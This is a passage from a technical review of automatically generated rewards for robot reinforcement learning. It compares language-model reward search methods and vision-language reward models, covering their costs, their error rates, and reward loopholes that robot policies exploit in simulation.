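In one run on Meta-World's button-press task, Eureka's method produced eight candidate rewards, all of which passed the checks for programming errors. After a million training steps on each reward, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The system kept the best reward and revised it, using a record of its separate terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. A designer who had written only the worst reward might have blamed the learning algorithm for the failure.

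The published methods performed surprisingly alike. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines successful ones, did best on three of the four suites. No other method consistently beat the rest by more than the uncertainty in the results.

The researchers then switched 30 design choices on and off in three of the methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing each policy as it was when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end of training
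- summarising the feedback for the language model
- scoring candidates by task success
- including the last four turns of the exchange with the model

Advice on how to write rewards had no clear effect. If none of the 30 choices made any difference, about one would appear to help by chance at the usual 95% level. Four appeared to help, which is more than chance would explain, though one of them could be a false positive. With only nine tasks, some of the other 26 may have real effects that were too small to detect. The third item on the list is another reason to think that success tests matter, because it is available only where somebody has defined task success.

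The researchers added five simple design choices to RDA to produce an unsupervised method, ERA-U. A supervised version, ERA-S, differed only in the score used to rank the candidates. ERA-S came first in the overall ranking and ERA-U second, though without a clear lead over REvolve. A search can therefore do well without the benchmark's score, at least on these tasks. The researchers did use success rates on four Meta-World tasks to choose ERA-U's design, but leaving those tasks out of the ranking did not change either method's place.

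More rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because most revisions only adjusted the weights of existing terms. Revision also didn't bring the rewards closer to the human-written ones. The researchers measured this with EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping. It is 0 for rewards that lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, three of the four methods they checked stayed at about 0.2. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. The distance had almost no correlation with how well the policies did. Two good rewards for the same task can evidently be quite different, as the two drawer rewards in the first section suggested.

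These benchmarks have been public for years, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's training data may have included information about them. This was less of a concern for Ma and colleagues in 2023, because their benchmarks were released around or after GPT-4's training cutoff. A current model's first drafts might be worse for a household task without a published reward than they were for Meta-World.

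### The cost of searching for fifty rewards

A full search in BIRD has five rounds of eight candidates, so it trains 40 policies. Repeating this for fifty tasks would take 2,000 trainings. At a million steps each, that is two billion simulated steps, twice as many as it takes to test all fifty Meta-World rewards once. With Eureka's original budget of 400 trainings per task, fifty tasks would take 20,000 trainings.

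The researchers published their total computing time for each suite, from which we can estimate the cost of one search and of fifty. (The first two rows include some much shorter searches by a cheaper method, CARD, so a full search would take slightly longer.)

| Suite | Hardware for one search | Average time per search | Time for 50 tasks, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 8 virtual processors | 5.3 hours | 11 days |
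| Gym MuJoCo | 8 virtual processors | 3.5 hours | 7 days |
| Assistax | 1 H200 graphics processor | 7.5 hours | 16 days |
| HumanoidBench | 1 H200 graphics processor | 24 hours | 49 days |

Each search also used about 1.5 million tokens (word fragments) of language-model text on average. The work still grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but most of it is now computation instead of human labour. Computers can search for all fifty rewards at the same time, whereas a single designer has to write them one by one. If researchers change the learning algorithm, they can rerun the searches, which takes another 2,000 training runs.

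The same search would be far too slow on physical robots. Gu and colleagues' door-opening run took two robots 2.5 hours, so forty similar runs would occupy both robots for 100 hours, and people would have to supervise much of that time.

Some methods need less policy training. CARD writes one reward per round and checks whether it ranks stored successes above stored failures before training on it, much as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does with a person's rankings. In BIRD, it used about a tenth as many simulated steps as the other methods. It performed worse, but by less than the researchers expected from the difference in training. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids policy training. A language model rewrites the robot's control program after each attempt, so a revision takes one trial instead of a full training run, though the paper predicts lower peak performance on tasks that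 benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

Simple tasks may not need a full search either. BIRD divided 16 candidates into rounds in different ways, from a single round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. On seven of ten Meta-World tasks, the division made no difference. On three harder ones, including picking up an object and inserting a peg, a single round did worst.

People still have to build the simulated scene and describe the task for every new task. In the BIRD experiments, some of the task descriptions were inaccurate, and there were camera views that hid the outcome from the vision-language model, which rated the videos anyway. People noticed these problems only by watching the videos themselves.

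A search may also save less human labour than it seems to. *Scalable Multi-Task Data Generation via Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that setting up a reward took roughly an hour, which is one of the few published figures for human time. Its rewards for two-handed tasks share a common form, and a person specifies only one target pose per hand for each task. These rewards worked about as well as task-specific ones for inserting an object and better for lifting, but less well for a task with several objects. At an hour each, fifty rewards would take little more than a working week, assuming the form suits all fifty tasks. It would not if they included, say, wiping a table and folding a towel.

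### Whether high scores meant the right behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated how fully the robot had completed its task and, except for the Gym MuJoCo clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmarks' scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means that the researchers and the benchmark ranked the clips in the same order.

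| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations on the last two suites have different causes. In Assistax, a robot might have to scratch a person's arm with the right amount of force. The raters often could not tell from the video whether the tool was touching the arm, so they were too generous, and the benchmark's results may well have been correct. The correlation is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76.

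HumanoidBench's walking reward gave high scores to unnatural movement. It combines terms for upright posture, a forward speed close to 1 metre per second and low effort, but does not require the robot to take steps. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the full reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the learning algorithm was not the cause, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned similar rewards.

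People, not a language model, wrote the HumanoidBench reward that contains this loophole. But a supervised search selects whichever candidate scores highest on that reward, so a better search may find such loopholes more reliably. The researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as these methods improve, unless the search also measures how natural the behaviour is.

Some of the unintended behaviour would be dangerous outside a simulator. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of a 300 kg object.

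The study had only two raters, both co-authors of the paper, so it is weak evidence of what people in general would accept. On the clips that both had rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. They agreed much more about the humanoids, where 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. A larger panel seems unlikely to have found those robots' movements natural, but it could well change the results for the manipulation tasks, where the raters were often unsure.

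Vision-language models cannot easily replace the human raters. For the best policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark's scores by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. It may therefore be hard to distinguish a good policy from a very good one in an unsupervised search.

### From simulator code to a physical robot

Generated rewards usually rely on the simulator's exact measurements, as Meta-World's do. This is not a problem if all training takes place in simulation, because the physical robot runs the finished policy without computing the reward. The robot must still supply the policy's inputs, and the simulation must closely resemble the real task.

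Xie and colleagues transferred policies for picking up and stacking cubes to a real robot arm. The policies required exact object positions, which the researchers had to estimate with a depth camera and a model that finds object outlines. Turcato and colleagues showed a two-armed robot following movements that its policies had produced in simulation, but reported no success rates for the physical robot.

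Some of the most impressive transfers from simulation to real robots involve walking robots, possibly because these robots measure most of what they need with built-in sensors. In *DrEureka* (2024), a language model wrote the reward and chose how widely to vary physical conditions, such as friction, during training. A four-legged robot learned to balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task for which no human-designed reward or training set-up existed. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a related system, Eurekaverse, in which a language model designs increasingly difficult obstacle courses. The parkour skills learned on these courses also transferred to a real robot.

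*AnyTask* (2025) uses language models to generate manipulation tasks and the policies that collect demonstrations in simulation. A policy trained only on these demonstrations worked on a real robot. If language models can also build the scenes, people will have less work to do for each task.

A robot that keeps learning after it leaves the simulator needs a reward that works on real measurements. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested generated rewards on such measurements without training a policy. People steered a real robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks, giving 625 pairs of one success and one failure per task. The paper then measured how often a generated reward scored the successful attempt in a pair higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt were right 62.5%, 47.9% and 51.3% of the time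 on the three tasks. Rewards written with guidance from the paper's proposed method were right 96.5% of the time on average. Reward code that looks reasonable can therefore fail to recognise success in real data, although a reward that passes this test may still be hard to learn from.

### One policy with many generated rewards

Eureka, Text2Reward, ARCHIE, RDA and the experiments in BIRD train a separate policy for each task. *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (Perez, Proux and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a single policy on nine simulated tasks with generated rewards. The policy received the written instruction, encoded as 512 numbers, along with the state. The researchers supplied the part of the reward that all nine tasks shared, such as a bonus for lifting the cube and a penalty for effort, and GPT-3.5 wrote only the part that depended on the instruction.

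The policy succeeded in well over 90% of attempts, but the researchers measured success against goal positions that the generated code had chosen. For at least three of the nine tasks, including holding a cube 20 cm above the centre of the table, those positions did not match the instruction. The policy could count as successful after moving the cube to the wrong place. All nine tasks also involved moving a single cube to some position, so one goal-reaching formula can reward them all without generated code.

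If a language model generates rewards separately for more varied tasks, the largest rewards could dominate the training of a shared policy, as they probably did in Meta-World's V1. With ARCHIE's formula, for example, a success can earn 20,000, while rewards for other tasks could be much smaller. Single-task experiments don't reveal this problem. PopArt might prevent it, and so might instructing the language model to keep every reward in the same range. An experiment on Meta-World's fifty tasks could test both remedies by training one shared policy on generated rewards and another on the hand-written ones.

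## Experiments in which vision-language models score the robot

Reward code can only use quantities that somebody has arranged to measure. A vision-language model could avoid this limit by judging the robot from video. If its scores were accurate enough, one model could score every task, and a user could specify each new task with a one-sentence instruction such as "place the radish in the pink bowl".

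Since late 2025, several teams have trained general reward models of this kind, and some have used them to improve policies on physical robots. The models work on some tasks absent from their training data. However, their accuracy varies widely between robots and scenes, and they sometimes reward failures, which a learning policy can exploit.

### Ways of turning a video into a reward

The simplest design uses a model, such as CLIP, that converts images and sentences into lists of numbers and gives a picture and its caption similar lists. The reward is the similarity between the lists for the current camera image and the instruction. In their July 2026 survey of the field, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues consider such scores a rough guide to meaning and not a calibrated measure of progress.

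In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) used a general vision-language model without further training. They showed it the video so far, stated that the robot completes the instruction, and asked whether the statement was true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer "True". Over 150 successful attempts, the reward averaged −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the right instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with an instruction for a different task. Scoring how likely the wording of the instruction was, given the video, worked less well, perhaps because any video with an apple in it makes the word "apple" likely, whether or not the robot peels it.

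Other models learn from the order of events in demonstrations. If a successful demonstration lasts 20 seconds, the frame at 5 seconds gets the label 25%. This produces huge numbers of labels without human effort, but it treats progress as elapsed time. If the robot spends the first 10 seconds searching for a cup, the frame at 10 seconds gets the label 50% even though the robot hasn't touched anything. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording, drawing on 24 collections of robot and human videos. They trained three separate models to estimate progress, judge completion, and choose which of two images is closer to the goal.

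VLAC and Robo-Dopamine, both from 2025, compare an earlier image with a later one and output the change in progress. Robo-Dopamine expresses a gain as a share of the progress that remained. Going from 40% to 70% counts as (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, because the robot has covered half the remaining distance. Falling from 70% to 40% counts as −0.3 / 0.7 = −0.43, because the robot has lost 43% of its earlier progress. The model also receives images of the start and the goal, so a new task needs a picture of the finished result as well as a sentence.

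Adding up many small changes can also add up their errors. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages three estimates of current progress, based on comparisons with the start, the goal and the previous image. It uses this average as a potential for reward shaping, so errors in the average should not change which policy is best, as long as there is also a correct task reward.

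The last group of models trains on robot attempts with scores or rankings. RoboReward and Robometer are the main examples.

| Model | What it receives, besides the instruction | What it outputs | Robot data it trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image–text similarity | One image | A similarity score | None |
| TOPReward | The video so far | Log-probability of "True" | None |
| Large Reward Models (progress version) | The current image, sometimes also the first | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | Frames labelled by their position in time |
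| Robo-Dopamine | Images of the start, the goal, before and after | Share of progress gained or lost | Over 3,400 hours of manipulation |
| RoboReward | The whole video | A score from 1 to 5 | Successes, altered copies of them, and attempts scored by people |
| Robometer | The video so far | Progress and success at each frame | Demonstrations, and pairs of better and worse attempts |

### Why one image cannot fix progress

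Suppose a robot has to move two identical blocks, one at a time, from a full tray into a box with high sides. Lifting a block and dropping it into the box each count for a quarter of the task, so the robot has made 25% progress when it has just lifted the first block and 75% when it has just lifted the second. If the camera can't see into the box and the tray still looks full, the images from these two moments may be almost identical. Any score based on one image must then be wrong at least once. The score with the smallest average squared error is 50%, which is wrong both times. Comparing images from just before and just after each lift doesn't help, because the two lifts look the same.

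Xu and colleagues tested this problem on a physical robot that had to fit a block onto four pegs, four times in a row. All the policies received a reward after each insertion. The policy trained on that reward alone completed 48 of 80 insertions. Adding progress scores based only on the current comparison did not help, with 46 completed. When the reward model also received images from earlier in the attempt, the policy completed 67. Also training the reward model on edited images of failures raised this to 71.

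Giving a model memory can also require more labels. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a model that keeps a running visual memory and can consider several possible progress values at once. They trained it on recordings of two tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, with labels for each task's stages and for the frames that showed mistakes. They focused on individual tasks because, they argue, training on a broad range of tasks does not by itself make progress estimates accurate.

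### How RoboReward turned successes into failures

Public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which teach a reward model little about failure. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, created the missing failures from the successes in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove".
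- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ended before the robot had finished.

Language models and vision-language models generated the new instructions and checked the scores, producing 54,135 altered examples. The researchers also included RoboArena, in which people had scored real attempts by trained policies. They converted every score to a five-point scale, where 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and 5 means the final scene meets every requirement.

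They then fine-tuned the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on 45,072 examples. Training without the altered examples raised the smaller model's average error on the five-point scale from 0.845 to 1.450. With the changed instructions but not the shortened videos, the error was 1.075. On RoboArena, where the training data already included real failures, the error stayed at about 0.8 in all three cases.

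### Twenty-two models on the same videos

The test set has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, with instructions that do not appear in the training data. People checked each score against its video and discarded those that did not match. Lee and colleagues gave the videos and instructions to 22 models. The table shows the average error of some of these models.

| Model | All videos | RoboArena only |
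|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 | 1.830 |

Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common, though 1 is in fact the most common. Most of these models did better than that, and the best was off by two-thirds of a point on average. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so current ones may be more accurate. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues compared several newer models on 60 recorded attempts. GPT-5.5 judged completion correctly 81.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 79.4%, and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 96.1%.

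The models' errors varied widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one collection from Austin and 1.37 on videos of a PR2 robot in Tokyo. Gemini 3 Pro's error ranged from 0.37 to 1.49. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.39 on a two-armed robot, more than twice its average. Somebody who installs a robot in a new kitchen therefore can't tell from a model's average error how accurate its scores will be there.

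### From lower errors to better policies

To test how reward accuracy affects learning, Lee and colleagues first refined policies on three simulated manipulation tasks, using reward models from different stages of training. Reward models that were more accurate on held-out attempts tended to produce better final policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Policies also improved faster with learned progress scores than with learned judgements of success or failure. With progress scores, they did nearly as well as with the simulator's true reward.

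These reward models had trained on the same three tasks, so the correlation doesn't show that a general benchmark predicts success on an unfamiliar task. A reward model can also have a low average error and still make the few errors that a policy will find, as the section on theory explained.

The physical test used two tasks for a robot arm: moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. Neither the tasks nor the settings appeared in the reward models' training data. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts, after equal practice.

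| Source of the reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly helped on two tasks that had no labels or reward formula. The model with the lower error on the benchmark also trained the better policies, although two models and two tasks are a small sample. With only 20 attempts each, even the gap between RoboReward and the person on the first task could be due to chance.

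### Ranking attempts when nobody can score them

Judging that a successful attempt was better than a failed one is easier than judging whether the failure got 30% or 40% of the way. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to train a model on failures that have no scores. The model learns progress from the timing of successful demonstrations, and learns to predict which of two videos better follows an instruction. Each pair is a success and a failure at the same task, videos of two different tasks, or a video and a copy that partly runs backwards. The training data include over a million recordings from 21 types of robot.

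The test set consisted of 976 new recordings, collected at three institutions in scenes that none of the compared models had trained on. The table shows how versions of Robometer did on them. The first measure is the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos. The second is Kendall's tau, which here measures how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

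| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure barely changed, while the second doubled. A program that only counted frames would score a perfect 1 on the first measure, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can distinguish success from failure. The two versions of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the second measure.

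The choice of test may also explain some contradictory results. Chen and colleagues report time correlations of 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.86 for Robometer, while Liang and colleagues report 0.40 for TOPReward and 0.94 for Robometer. The two groups used different videos and different correlation formulas. In all of these comparisons, the researchers' own model performed best overall.

On a physical robot, at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Robometer also detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene.

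Wu and colleagues found much smaller effects when they refined a policy in simulation on long tasks from ManiSkill3, which their models had not trained on. The policy's success rate started at 55.6%. It reached 58.9% with rewards from their progress model, 60.7% with the simulator's true reward and 57.4% with Robometer's rewards, but fell to 53.4% with RoboReward's and 51.1% with TOPReward's. Most of these differences could be noise, because they trained only one policy with each reward and repeated evaluations of the same policy typically differed by one to three points.

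Their results on physical robots were stronger. They had an existing policy make 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored the recordings with a reward model, and trained the policy to imitate the high-scoring attempts. The table shows successes out of 60 for the new policies.

| Task | Starting policy | Scores from untuned Qwen3-VL | Scores from the tuned progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe into bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
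| Can onto cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Tissue out of box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

No human had to score the attempts. The tuned model helped on all four tasks, while the general-purpose model made the policy worse on two. The general-purpose model helped more on the tissue task, so a user who tried only that task would have concluded that it was better at scoring.

### Rewarded failures and missed successes

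A reward model can reward a failure (a false positive) or miss a success (a false negative). False positives are usually more harmful, especially early in training. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the reward model rewards every success but also 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards 50 successes and 95 failures, so about two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures. This is one reason to start from a competent policy. If the policy already succeeds half the time, the same model rewards 500 successes and 50 failures, so only one in eleven rewarded attempts is a failure.

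If the false positives are random, the policy can still improve, because a success earns 1 while a failure earns 0.1 on average. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the model passes every attempt in which the robot picks up the wrong object, that mistake earns as much as a success and may be easier to make. Liang and colleagues saw this with RoboReward, which often gave its highest score for picking up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

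False negatives mostly slow learning down. In the example above, a model that misses 10% of successes and passes no failures gives 45 correct rewards instead of 50. But a model that always rejects one valid way of doing the task would teach the policy to avoid that way.

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, compared the effects of two kinds of judging error. Their system divides a task into steps, rewards progress within the current step, and moves to the next when a judge confirms that the current one is complete. On some Meta-World tasks, they replaced the judge with one that made errors at a chosen rate. Policies succeeded 94.0% of the time when the judge made no errors, 66.0% when it missed 30% of completed steps, and 21.8% when it accepted 30% of incomplete steps as complete. A later check can correct a missed step, but accepting an incomplete step immediately gives the policy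 a bonus and makes the system start rewarding the wrong step.

Querying the judge more often can make learning worse. If it wrongly passes an incomplete step of the task 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 10% over two checks and 64% over twenty. With a real vision-language model as the judge, policies for Meta-World succeeded 12.7% of the time when the system queried the model every 16 simulated steps, and 31.4% when it did so every 128.

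### Learning without a competent starting policy

The policies in the physical experiments could already do their tasks some of the time. The RoboStep researchers also trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks, including 50 from Meta-World, using different rewards. The table shows average success rates.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |
| RoboStep, with rules that check simulator measurements | 58.8% |
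| RoboStep, with a vision-language model as judge | 49.0% |
| SOLE-R1, another progress model | 11.8% |
| Success only | 8.8% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| Large Reward Models (progress version) | 6.5% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |

Four of the five general progress models did no better than a reward given only for success. The test may be unfair to some of them. RoboReward, for example, scores finished attempts. A policy learning from scratch also makes movements unlike those in most robot recordings. Even so, the results are strong evidence against using these models to replace Meta-World's fifty rewards with a one-sentence description of each task.

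RoboStep did much better with a vision-language model that only had to judge whether a step was complete. But this version still needs the same simulator measurements as the systems in the previous section, because a language model wrote the reward for each step as code that uses them. The visual judge helped most where completion is hard to define by a formula. On tasks with liquids, policies succeeded 51.9% of the time with the visual judge and 39.5% with rules. On tasks with cloth and other soft objects, the figures were 31.5% and 27.0%.

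### Speed and fine detail

According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, current models are often too slow to query at every control step. Wu and colleagues measured about 0.36 seconds for a progress score and about 7 seconds for a comparison with written reasoning. Their training runs lasted about 768,000 simulated steps, with one query every ten steps, or about 76,800 queries. On a single processor, that many progress scores would take nearly 8 hours, and that many comparisons would take more than 6 days.

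The survey also describes most progress estimates as too coarse. Many models use a few frames or broad scores, so they can miss a slipping grasp or a slightly misaligned peg. Robometer trains on eight frames from each video, which would be ten seconds apart if they covered a 70-second attempt. Liang and colleagues add that their model cannot measure contact forces, so it may not recognise a weak grasp until the object falls. In the BIRD experiments, a vision-language model was also poor at judging the best policies. Tasks that need a precise fit or a gentle touch may still require additional sensors.

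### What a new task still costs

If users specify a new task with just a sentence, the model has to give similar scores however they phrase it. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,390 robot recordings and 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. In one case, a model gave the same video opposite scores when the instruction changed from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to an equivalent sentence that began with "After".

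When the rewordings only used synonyms, some videos still received a score of 1 or 2 with one wording and a 4 or 5 with another. This happened for 15% of videos with GPT-5.1, 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with RoboReward 8B. When the rewordings described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse, the figures were 30%, 16% and 11%. RoboReward had an advantage because the videos came from its own benchmark. A user could reduce the problem by averaging the scores for several wordings, which would take more computing time but little human work.

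The experiments with the toy monkey, the drawer and the tissue box suggest that a reward model can sometimes score a new task without labels or demonstrations for it. But labels still help a great deal on unfamiliar data. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on a separate collection of robot failures and corrections covering 16 tasks. Without further training, its agreement with the correct ranking of attempts was 0.44. Fine-tuning on 11,000 recordings from that collection raised it to 0.80.

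Even a model that needs no labels for training must be checked against some, because accuracy varies so much between scenes. Suppose a user wants to be fairly sure that a model mistakes fewer than 2% of failures for successes on a new task. MT-Opt's detector roughly met this standard after training on thousands of labelled images per task. If the model makes no such mistake on 150 randomly chosen failures, the user can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. At ten seconds a video (an invented figure), judging 150 failures takes 25 minutes. A hundred tasks would require 15,000 judgements and take about 42 hours. A policy's failures also change as it learns, so somebody would have to repeat the check during training.
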